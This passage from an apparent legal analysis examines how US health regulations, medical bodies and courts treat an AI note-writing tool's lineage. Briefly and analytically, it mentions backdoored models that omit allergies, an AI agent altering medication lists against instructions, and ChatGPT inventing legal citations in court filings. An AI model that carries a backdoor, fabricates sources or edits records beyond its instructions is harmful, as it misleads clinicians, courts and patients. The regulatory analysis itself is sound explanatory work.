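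The clinic also has no duty to check that the vendor keeps its promises, as HHS acknowledged in its January 2025 proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. A clinic is at fault for a vendor's violations if it "knew of a pattern" of them and did not take reasonable steps to stop them, according to the Privacy Rule text reprinted in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. Minnesota's lawyers, by contrast, are responsible for some things they reasonably should have known, so a clinic that never asks is better protected under this HIPAA provision than a lawyer would be.

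### A risk analysis of Wardnote

The clinic is more likely to learn about the model from its own risk analysis. The Security Rule requires the clinic to make an "accurate and thorough assessment" of risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information. Integrity means nobody has altered or destroyed the information without authority, and availability means authorised people can use it when they need it. The vendor, as a business associate, must do its own analysis. HHS guidance lists elements that every analysis must include but does not prescribe a method.

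For Wardnote, the clinic would first identify the recording, the transcript, the draft and the signed note as the information to protect, then trace where each is stored and sent. The guidance suggests asking whether vendors or consultants create, receive, maintain or transmit patient data. If the clinic asks Wardnote's vendor this, it should learn that the transcripts go to another company's model. The vendor will probably also name the model's developer, whose identity is part of the model's lineage, although the clinic asked only about data.

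The clinic then identifies threats and vulnerabilities. A thief could take the tablet, an intruder could break into the vendor's servers, or the developer could keep transcripts longer than agreed. An outage could leave doctors without that day's drafts. The clinic compares these with the protections it already has, such as encryption, individual logins and the doctor's review of each draft.

The clinic then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat and combines them into a level of risk. The theft of an encrypted tablet might be fairly likely but do little harm, while a break-in at the vendor might be less likely but expose every patient the clinic has recorded. The clinic might rate the risk of a break-in high and have the vendor delete recordings after a week.

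Finally, the clinic documents the analysis and keeps it up to date. The guidance sets no interval but mentions reviews every year and every three years. The Security Rule also requires a new evaluation when operational changes affect security, but a clinic cannot evaluate a model change it doesn't know about.

HHS audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017, and reports that only 14% of the covered entities and 17% of the business associates were substantially meeting their risk analysis duties. The audits are old, but they suggest that HIPAA's requirements are a poor guide to what clinics know about their vendors.

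### Where the chain of contracts ends

HIPAA's contracts follow the patient data, so whether they reach the model's developer depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who needs a HIPAA contract | Is the model's developer included? |
|---|---|---|
| Wardnote as sold, with a model rented from its developer | The vendor, the developer, any cloud host | Yes, because it receives transcripts |
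| Wardnote rebuilt on an open-weight model that the vendor runs on rented servers | The vendor and the cloud host | No |
| A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines | Nobody, unless an outside contractor handles patient data | No |
| A hospital's law firm uploading patient records to Redmargin | The law firm, Redmargin's vendor, the cloud host | No |

Even in the first row, the contract covers what the developer does with the transcripts. It does not have to cover what the developer trained the model on, whether it distilled the model from another one, or how the model behaved in safety tests.

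The hospital in the third row has the most control over its model, but it would not need a business associate contract even if it had downloaded the weights from an anonymous account on a file-sharing site. This makes sense for privacy, since the patient data never leaves the building. However, it means the contract rules don't cover a model's origin in the one arrangement where the hospital has no vendor to ask about it.

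### Training on patient data

HIPAA bears more on whether patient data can go into future models than on what data went into existing ones. Under the Privacy Rule text reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, a business associate may use patient information only as its contract permits or the law requires. With some exceptions, it also may not do anything with the data that would be unlawful for the clinic. Whether Wardnote's vendor can train on consultations therefore depends on the contract and on what the clinic itself could lawfully do.

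A clinic can use patient data without each patient's permission for its own "health care operations". The eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, as of August 2026, includes quality assessment and improvement among these operations, as long as producing generalizable knowledge is not the main purpose of any resulting studies. Work designed to produce such knowledge counts as research, which has separate rules. The definition of health care operations also mentions training, but only of people.

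A clinic that fine-tunes a note-writing model on its own doctors' notes can reasonably argue that it is improving quality. The argument is weaker for a vendor training a product to sell to other clinics, because much of the benefit goes to the vendor. The vendor might instead call the training "data aggregation", which means combining data from several covered entities for analyses that relate to their operations. That description fits comparing error rates across the vendor's customers better than training a commercial model.

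De-identification avoids most of these difficulties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) allows a covered entity to use patient information to create de-identified data, or to give it to a business associate for that purpose, even if the covered entity will never use the result. Data counts as de-identified if someone removes 18 kinds of identifier or if a qualified expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Wardnote's recordings would be hard to de-identify, because voice prints are on the list of identifiers and patients mention relatives and employers in conversation.

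Once patient data meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, the Privacy Rule no longer applies to it and the vendor can train on it. The vendor needs permission in its contract to de-identify patient data, so the clinic should look for a clause granting that permission, which may amount to consent to training. A different clinic that later buys the resulting model has no right under HIPAA to learn whose consultations went into it.

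A model trained on identifiable data may reveal it. HHS warned in 2025 that generative AI tools have reproduced names and personal information from their training data. It also said that HIPAA protects patient information in the training data and prediction models that a regulated organisation maintains for its covered functions. A clinic therefore has a privacy reason to ask whether a model was trained on identifiable patient records. This reason does not extend to other training data, such as ordinary web pages.

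### The Security Rule changes proposed in 2025

HHS's January 2025 proposal would require more checking of vendors, but it is not in force. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, and had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda moved the projected date to July 2027 and classes the rule as a "long-term action" (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). The law firm Clark Hill suggests HHS may be considering a narrower version.

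In November 2026, the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, was still discussing what the proposed Security Rule update "would" require (*HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources*, 2026). HHS says the current Security Rule remains in effect until it finishes the rulemaking. If HHS published a final rule in July 2027 and kept its proposed timetable, most duties would apply from about March 2028. In November 2026, HHS finalised a separate HIPAA rule, which amends the Privacy Rule to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights to their information (Alder, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, 2026).

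The proposal would require a written inventory of "technology assets", including software, with the name, version and location of each asset and the person accountable for it. The clinic would update the inventory at least once a year and whenever something relevant changed, such as a software upgrade. It would also draw a network map showing how patient data moves into, through and out of its systems.

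In its explanation of the proposal, HHS says it would expect the inventory to list AI software that handles or interacts with electronic patient data, including software trained on such data. But the clinic's inventory would not include an asset that another company controls entirely, and that company would appear only on the network map. The clinic would probably list Wardnote, as HHS says it would list a cloud-based records system. Wardnote runs on a rented model that the model's developer controls, so the version number in the inventory would most likely be the Wardnote app's, not the model's.

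Under the proposal, a hospital that runs its own model would have to list the model and its version. This is the one case where the contract rules require nothing. The hospital would not have to record the training data or, if the model was fine-tuned, the base model.

The proposal would also stop a clinic from relying on a vendor's assurances alone. At least once every 12 months, each business associate would have to verify in writing that it had put the required technical safeguards in place. A person with cybersecurity expertise would have to analyse the company's systems, and someone with authority to act for the company would have to certify the analysis. HHS justified this by saying that many covered entities had entrusted data to companies with inadequate safeguards, and that some of those companies were so dominant that customers felt they had no alternative.

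The safeguards include access controls, encryption and audit logs. The expert could be the vendor's own employee and would not need to examine how the model behaves. Wardnote's vendor would collect verification from the developer, and the clinic would collect it only from the vendor. The proposal would require the vendor to tell the clinic within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan, for example after a ransomware attack, but it has no similar requirement for a change of model.

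### What HHS has said about AI

The explanation of the 2025 proposal also contains HHS's fullest discussion of AI under HIPAA. HHS expects an organisation interested in using an AI tool to include the tool in its risk analysis, which must consider, "among other things", the type and amount of patient data the tool accesses, who receives that data and who receives the output. HHS also recommends the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a "helpful resource". These passages interpret existing duties, but HHS published them to explain a rule it has not adopted, so they have less authority than a regulation.

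Other official statements add little. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, deals mainly with discrimination. According to a trade-press report, *Feds Tell Health Sector to Watch for Bias in AI Decisions*, the letter also reminds providers that their use of AI must comply with HIPAA.

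In December 2025, HHS asked the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC urged HHS to put privacy first. HHS later gave an update on its plans to accelerate adoption, according to The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI*. The compliance company HIPAA Certify says the Office for Civil Rights has not issued any AI-specific HIPAA regulations.

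### Whether a risk analysis must cover model tampering

Someone who can alter a model's weights or training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. A backdoored note-writing model might omit allergies from certain patients' notes. If the Security Rule requires clinics to consider that possibility, they need to know something about where the model came from and who has changed it.

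The argument for such a duty starts with the eCFR regulation, which requires a clinic to protect patient information against "reasonably anticipated threats" to its integrity. A tampered model could corrupt records, just as an intruder could. HHS guidance also defines risk broadly, including unintentional errors and omissions. It lists "inaccurate data entry" among human threats and flaws in the development of information systems among vulnerabilities. On this view, an analysis that covered the vendor's passwords but ignored a model of unknown origin would hardly be "thorough".

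The narrower reading relies on the definition of integrity, which concerns information altered or destroyed "in an unauthorized manner." The clinic has authorised Wardnote to write drafts. If Wardnote leaves out an allergy, it has written a bad draft but has not altered an existing record, and the doctor still has to approve the text. The guidance also says that its definitions do not modify the Security Rule. It describes the vulnerabilities that an organisation must document as those that could lead to "inappropriate access to or disclosure of" patient information. HHS's list of things to consider about AI tools is about where data goes, although the words "among other things" show that the list is not exhaustive.

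For a drafting tool like Wardnote, the narrower reading is more convincing. Otherwise almost any clinical mistake made with software would be a security matter, and the Security Rule would become a general standard for software quality. Deliberate tampering is harder to exclude, because whoever planted the backdoor had no authority to change the clinic's records. The rule would still cover it only if the clinic could "reasonably anticipate" it, which depends on evidence about how often such attacks occur and whether the backdoors survive further training.

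The broader reading is stronger when a model can edit records by itself. The Security Rule separately requires policies to protect patient data from "improper alteration or destruction". If an AI agent changed a medication list against its instructions, that would seem to count as improper alteration, whether the cause was tampering or poor training. But organisations may choose any reasonable security measures, considering cost and their own size. A clinic could deny the agent permission to edit medication lists, or require a doctor to approve each change, without investigating the model's lineage.

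A hospital that downloads a model and lets it edit records has the clearest reason to investigate the model. It has no vendor's assurances to rely on, and it can easily check that the file matches the one the developer published. If the hospital skipped that check, HHS could plausibly find its risk analysis incomplete. The check would show that nobody had altered the file since publication, but not whether the developer had trained the model well or tested it for deception.

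## What medical rules beyond HIPAA say about the model itself

HIPAA governs patient data, so it applies to a model's developer only when the developer handles that data. Several other federal rules cover how a clinical tool works, including which facts about a patient it uses and what data its makers used to develop it. None of them requires a doctor to trace a model's lineage. The closest rule requires developers of health-record software to describe the training data behind their predictive tools, and that requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

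### Tools that use race, sex or age

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applied the ban to clinical tools. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives May 1, 2025 as the compliance date. The provision was still in the federal text when CustomsMobile, a site that reprints regulations, last checked it in February 2026.

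Under the regulation, a health provider must make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each tool. The duty falls on the organisation that provides the care. DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments, including most hospitals and clinics and many doctors who own a practice. The rule does not give an employed doctor a separate duty to investigate, and it does not cover a vendor merely for selling a tool.

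The tools don't have to involve AI. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, formulas, calculators and treatment guidelines alongside algorithms. The duty to identify inputs is easy to meet for a formula. Some equations for kidney function used to adjust for race, for example, and anyone who read them could see it. But the hospital has to ask the vendor or find the documentation to identify the inputs to a commercial risk score.

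A language model has no fixed list of inputs. Wardnote's model receives whatever people said in the consulting room, which often includes the patient's age and sex. It is unclear whether a transcript "measures" age if the patient mentions it. It is also unclear whether a tool that drafts notes supports clinical decisions, although the next doctor to see the patient may well rely on the note.

HHS lets providers decide how to identify these tools. Its January 2025 letter suggests reading published research, keeping a register of AI tools, and asking vendors which variables their tools use. When judging whether a provider made reasonable efforts, HHS may consider the provider's size and resources, whether it customised the tool, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A two-doctor clinic that asked Wardnote's vendor and kept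 the answer would probably have done enough.

The rule requires a clinic to ask about a model's inputs, but not about its training data. A model that never receives a patient's race can still learn from its training data to treat some names or postcodes differently. Facchini's startup pitches showed a related effect. DLA Piper observes that the rule does not directly address this kind of implicit bias. The general ban on discrimination still applies whatever the cause, so a hospital that knew its tool had learned from very few Black patients would have trouble defending a decision to ignore that.

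### The training-data label and its removal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 96% of hospitals use certified products. The conditions ONC sets for developers could therefore affect nearly every hospital.

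A rule called HTI-1 required developers that included a predictive tool in their certified software to give users a set of facts about the tool, called source attributes. A predictive tool was one that derived relationships from training data and produced a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among the attributes the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, any demographic data it used, and descriptions of its training and test data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 attributes in all, which also covered validation, performance and maintenance plans. Developers had to describe the tool's risks and manage them.

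If a hospital were considering a sepsis alert built into its record system, its AI committee could learn from the attributes who built the alert and whether the patients in the training data resembled the hospital's own. Much of that is lineage, and no other federal rule has required a company to give hospitals as much lineage information.

The label suited older kinds of model better than tools built on language models. It had no separate entry for a base model, so a vendor that fine-tuned a downloaded model could name itself as developer, describe its own training data, and leave readers unsure which model it had started from. A drafted note also doesn't fit well into a definition based on predictions and recommendations. Wardnote would have been outside the rule because it was sold separately from the record system, and the duty applied to tools that record-software developers supplied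 in their own certified products.

ONC later proposed to drop the label in a rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory position on AI. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the label to the nutrition label on food.

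The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that ONC retreated on many of the other criteria and removed only 14. But it removed the label entirely. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes three deletions: the display of source attributes and the duties to keep them up to date and to manage the tools' risks. GAO's review of the rule for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that start on January 1. Until then, developers of certified software must still supply the attributes.

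Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for removing the label: clinicians rarely opened it during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

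The commenters have the stronger argument. Doctors ignored the label at the bedside, which is a good reason to stop requiring a display there, but ONC could still have kept the document for buyers. The projected savings of $1.55 billion are not decisive either, because they cover the whole rule and don't show what the label cost. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, also argues that fewer requirements will give developers more time for what providers need and bring more competitors into the market. A hospital with several products to choose from may be able to insist on disclosure, but a small clinic already committed to one record system has less bargaining power.

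Relying on the nondiscrimination rule also leaves a gap. The rule requires hospitals to find out whether a tool uses demographic inputs, which developers of health record software had to disclose on the label. After December 28, hospitals must still find out, but those developers no longer have to tell them. HHS may consider what the developer told the hospital. A hospital may therefore be excused if the developer refuses to answer, but it would still know less about the tool than before.

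Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again at every model update. It also advises them to record how often staff override a tool, and cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, to show why. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human clinical review, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. They did this by checking the decisions, without any information about how the models had been trained. But the vendors receive part of the savings from denials, and a buyer would learn that only from a disclosure or a contract.

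### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

ONC also pointed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, including some software. Congress limited that power in 2016. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it passes a test with four parts:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
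2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading. FDA issued this guidance on January 29, 2026, to replace a version that was three weeks old. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks selling an unauthorised device.

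In its basic form, Wardnote would probably not be a device, because it turns a conversation into a note and does not recommend treatment. The FDA's examples of permitted functions include summaries of patient data such as discharge papers. If the vendor added a list of follow-up tests for the doctor to consider, the product would have to meet all the criteria for non-device software. It still could, since the FDA accepts lists of options. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria.

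Other additions would change the answer. If Wardnote analysed the patient's voice for signs of Parkinson's disease, it would probably fail the first part, because it would measure a signal from the body. If it warned of a stroke that needed treatment within minutes, it would fail the fourth, because the doctor would not have time to review its reasons. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

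Lineage might matter under the fourth part. So that a doctor can review a recommendation independently, the FDA advises the maker to describe the tool's purpose, the inputs it needs, and how the algorithm was developed and validated. The description should cover the data relied on in enough detail for the doctor to judge whether the data represent their patients. It should also summarise the clinical studies that tested the algorithm and name any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. The software should alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA wants plain language and does not accept complexity or trade secrets as reasons to leave out basic information.

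A vendor using someone else's language model can follow only part of this advice. It can describe the guidelines its product searches and the studies it ran, but usually not the base model's training text, because the model's developer has not told the vendor what that text was. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, so a vendor has little help deciding whether "the data relied upon" includes the training text.

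In one of its examples, the FDA would not regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation. It would regulate the same software if nobody could confirm that its information came from "well-understood and accepted sources." A general model has learned from an enormous and mostly undisclosed body of text, which a strict reader could call unverifiable information. On this reading, few products built on general models could recommend a diagnosis without FDA review.

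The looser reading fits the statute better. The legal test is whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, and that basis can be a guideline or a study that the software cites. If Wardnote suggested a kidney test and linked to the guideline that recommends it for patients on a certain drug, the doctor could check the guideline, the prescription and the last test result without knowing how the model was trained. The FDA also lets makers use other approaches, provided the doctor can still review the basis independently. In effect, Congress accepted a doctor's ability to check the answer in place of government review of the model.

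Checking the software's reasons works less well for omissions, because the software gives no reasons for a test it failed to suggest. A paediatrician who knew that the developers had validated the product only on adults would know to expect such gaps. This is presumably why the FDA wants makers to describe their validation data even when they cite their sources.

The maker is responsible for all of these disclosures. The exemption also depends on how the maker intends doctors to use the software, so a doctor's approving every suggestion unread does not turn the product into a device. The doctor may be negligent, but a court or a medical board would decide that.

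### AI products that the FDA does review

When software counts as a medical device, the FDA can ask its maker for much more information about the model. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled device software should put in their applications and labels. Under the draft, makers should explain how they collected and labelled their training data, how they kept test data separate, and how performance varies between groups of patients. If they used a pre-trained model, they should also explain how they obtained it and what data it was pre-trained on.

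That is a direct question about lineage, and the only one about a base model in these federal texts, but the answer goes to the FDA. For users, the draft recommends labels that explain what the AI does, what inputs it needs, how it performed and what its limits are. It offers a sample model card as one way to present this information. A hospital would learn about the pre-trained model only if the maker put it on the label or the agency's public summary mentioned it.

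A device maker can also send the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make later and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA advised makers to tell users that a device has such a plan and to update the label when they change the device. Nothing comparable applies to changes in Wardnote's model.

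Hospitals can consult the FDA's public list of authorised AI devices. In 2025 the agency said on that list that it would explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models, its term for large general models that can serve as a base. Buyers could then see that a device has a base model to ask about, even if the tag did not name the model.

### Where the vendor's country matters

A federal rule addresses the national security concerns that a Chinese model may raise for hospitals. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) introduced 28 CFR Part 202, which prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give foreign adversaries bulk access to Americans' data. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a page for researchers at the CU Anschutz medical campus, gives April 8, 2025 as the effective date and lists the countries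 of concern as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

The rule applies when a "covered person" gets access to the data. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* explains that this includes organisations based in one of those countries, organisations at least half owned by one, and individuals who live there. For health data, "bulk" means information about more than 10,000 Americans over twelve months. The rule covers encrypted data and, unlike HIPAA's Privacy Rule, de-identified data, so removing names from the data does not exempt it.

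A covered data transaction must give a country of concern or a covered person access to the data, according to the definition CustomsMobile reproduces in its May 2025 text. It must also be a sale or similar transfer of data (data brokerage), or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. The rule generally prohibits data brokerage, but it allows the three types of agreement if the American party meets federal security requirements, which are meant to keep the covered person from seeing usable data.

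These definitions lead to different results for two products with the same Chinese model inside:

| Arrangement | Does a covered person get access to patient data? | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Wardnote's vendor downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on American servers with American staff | No | No |
| The vendor rents the same model through an API run by its developer in China | Yes, to every transcript | Yes, above 10,000 patients |
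| The vendor runs the model itself but hires the developer to maintain the servers, with permission to log in | Yes, through the maintenance work | Yes, above 10,000 patients |
| The vendor rents an American model from a hosting company in Singapore that the Chinese state half owns | Yes, through the host | Yes, above 10,000 patients |

The rule applies to the last arrangement, which uses an American model, but not to the first, whose model has a Chinese lineage, so a buyer who asked only where the model came from would get both wrong.

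A clinic with 3,000 patients is well below the size threshold, but a vendor that serves a hundred such clinics is far above it. The rule binds any American person or company that takes part in the transaction, so in the second arrangement the duty falls mainly on Wardnote's vendor, which signs the agreement with the Chinese developer. A hospital that signed such an agreement itself would have the same duty. The rule applies to people who knew or reasonably should have known what they were doing, so a large hospital takes a risk if it doesn't ask who owns its vendor and who can log in to its systems.

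The Justice Department did consider one way a model can carry data. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting the Transfer of Certain Sensitive U.S. Person* explains that giving a covered person AI-generated information based on bulk personal identifiers can be prohibited data brokerage if the recipient knows the algorithm and can use it to recover the identifiers. A hospital that trained a model on its patients' records and licensed it to a Chinese company should therefore check whether the model could reveal those records. This restriction concerns American data leaving the country inside a model, so it gives a hospital no reason to investigate a foreign model that it runs itself.

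### What medical bodies advise

State medical boards can discipline the individual doctor, so their expectations matter most to a doctor like Wardnote's user. In April 2024, the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted a policy recommending that boards hold doctors responsible for their use of AI and for any resulting harm. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason, and having none may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

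The Federation recognised that doctors often cannot explain how a model produced its output. It still expects them to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool arrived at a recommendation and to justify following or rejecting it. A doctor could usually do both using the patient's record and the medical literature. The Federation also asks doctors to be alert to bias. Knowing about a tool's training data would help with that, but the policy does not make a doctor's licence depend on identifying the base model. Each state's board decides whether to adopt the policy.

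The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, puts the duty to disclose on developers. Under its November 2023 principles, the information a developer should give a buyer or doctor before purchase includes the tool's intended population, its limits, how it was validated, and who designed it. The developer should also disclose the training data's provenance, size, completeness, time period, diversity and label accuracy, as well as how it maintains the algorithm and whether it uses current patients' data for further training.

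The AMA advises buyers and doctors to consider carefully whether to use a product if its developer will not supply this information, and says that disclosure matters more as the risk to patients grows. Of the medical texts, this advice comes closest to making doctors gatekeepers, because it treats a developer's refusal to disclose as a possible reason not to buy. But few vendors whose products are built on large commercial models could supply everything on the list. A doctor who insisted on knowing the provenance and completeness of a general model's training data would have to give up most note-writing tools, including some that work well.

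The association takes a different approach to liability, arguing that a doctor should not be liable for a tool's performance if the doctor neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. It wants liability to fall on those best placed to know about the risks and prevent harm. The phrase "reason to know" could be read to include a duty to ask. A doctor who skipped a published safety warning would have had reason to know, but one who never asked which model was inside Wardnote probably would not, unless there were specific concerns about that model. The AMA advocates for doctors, so its view of their liability is not neutral, and courts need not accept it.

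For hospitals, the most influential private body is the Joint Commission, which accredits them. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance is voluntary and added no accreditation standards. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety reports, bias and staff training. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor before adopting a tool how it tested and validated the product, whether it evaluated relevant biases, and whether it can validate or adjust the tool on a sample of local patients. The hospital should keep monitoring the tool after adopting it.

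These are mostly questions about performance, and they suit hospitals with the staff to act on the answers. A test on local patients can show that a tool misses drug allergies in consultations held through an interpreter, and the hospital can follow the guidance without knowing what in the tool's training caused the problem.

CHAI also publishes a model card for health AI, which a vendor fills in and gives to buyers. The card has fields for the developer, the version, the intended patients and users, known risks and biases, the data used in development, performance and fairness measures, and maintenance plans. It also has a line for any foundation models the application uses. If Wardnote's vendor completed that line honestly, the clinic would know whose model wrote its notes.

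CHAI's card includes the question that HTI-1's label left out. But vendors do not have to fill in the card, and nobody routinely checks the answers. CHAI designed it partly to help developers meet HTI-1, and that reason for completing it ends on December 28. Hospitals can replace the incentive by refusing to buy without a card, which the AMA's principles would support. The card also has no entry for tests of whether a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, so a clinic that wanted those results would have to request them separately.

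### The medical texts compared

This table uses the same codes as the table for lawyers, except that "yes" here also covers texts that call for disclosure of the item. A "yes" does not always mean that the doctor gets the information, so the second column shows who has the duty.

| Text | Who bears the duty | Who receives the data | Performance | Lineage | Alignment properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
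| HIPAA rules | Clinic or hospital, and vendors that handle patient data | Yes: contracts and risk analysis | No | Partly: only where origin creates a security risk | No |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospital, clinic or practice owner | No | Partly: risk of discrimination | No: a tool's inputs, not its training | No |
| HTI-1, until December 28, 2026 | Developer of certified record software | No | Yes: validation and performance | Partly: developer and training data, but no entry for a base model | No |
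| HTI-5, from December 28, 2026 | Nobody | No | No | No | No |
| FDA guidance on exempt decision software | Maker | No | Yes: clinical validation | Partly: development data | No |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Maker, mostly in its application to the FDA | No | Yes: including differences between patient groups | Yes: including pre-trained models | No |
| 28 CFR Part 202 | Any American party to the transaction | Yes: the recipient's country and ownership | No | No | No |
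| Federation of State Medical Boards (2024) | Doctor | Partly: patient privacy | Partly: reasons for following or rejecting an output | Partly: bias that training data may cause | No |
| AMA principles (2023) | Developer discloses, buyer or doctor considers | Yes: policy on data use | Yes: validation and limits | Partly: training data in detail | No |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | Hospital | Yes: privacy and security | Yes: validation, local testing and monitoring | Partly: bias and fit with local patients | No |
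| CHAI model card | Vendor, voluntarily | Partly: security practices | Yes: performance and fairness measures | Yes: foundation models and development data | No |

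## What courts and disciplinary bodies have punished

No court, licensing board or government agency is known to have penalised a lawyer, doctor, law firm or hospital for failing to find out an AI model's lineage. Judges have repeatedly punished lawyers for filing unchecked AI output, and HHS has collected payments from health providers that skipped risk analyses or lacked required vendor contracts. Courts could still find a duty to ask about lineage under existing negligence law. But a client or patient who sued would have to prove that asking would have prevented the harm, which is very hard when someone has concealed the defect.

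### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. When the airline's lawyers questioned whether the cases existed, the court ordered copies. According to Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the lawyer admitted what had happened only when he faced a motion for sanctions. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that they also had to notify their client and every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

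The lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court. The lawyer who did the research told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He could have learned that without knowing who trained the model or on what data.

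In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using "a reliable artificial intelligence tool", but that existing rules give attorneys "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. He applied that role to what lawyers file and did not say they must choose their tools with care, though a future litigant could argue that the word "reliable" implies such a duty.

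*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a decision of the federal district court in northern Alabama, involved lawyers who did not know that a colleague had used AI. The firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prison system. A partner asked ChatGPT for authorities to add to two motions and checked none of them. The colleague who had drafted the motions looked over the additions for typing errors, then signed and filed the motions, which contained five bad citations. The head of their practice group, whose name was on both motions, had skimmed one and not read the other.

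Judge Manasco found no rule that covered this. Rule 11 exempts discovery motions like these, and she was not persuaded that Alabama's Rule 3.3 applied, because it forbids only knowing false statements. She instead used the court's inherent power to discipline the lawyers who appear before it, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. The two who had not known about ChatGPT received the same sanctions as the partner who used it, because they made no effort to check filings that carried their names.

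The judge did not sanction the firm. It had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks before anyone used it for research. None of the precautions she credited involved investigating the model behind ChatGPT.

*Johnson* shows that a court can punish a lawyer even when no specific rule applies, but only for conduct close to bad faith. Never asking Redmargin's vendor about its base model would hardly qualify, unless the lawyer had ignored a specific warning about the model.

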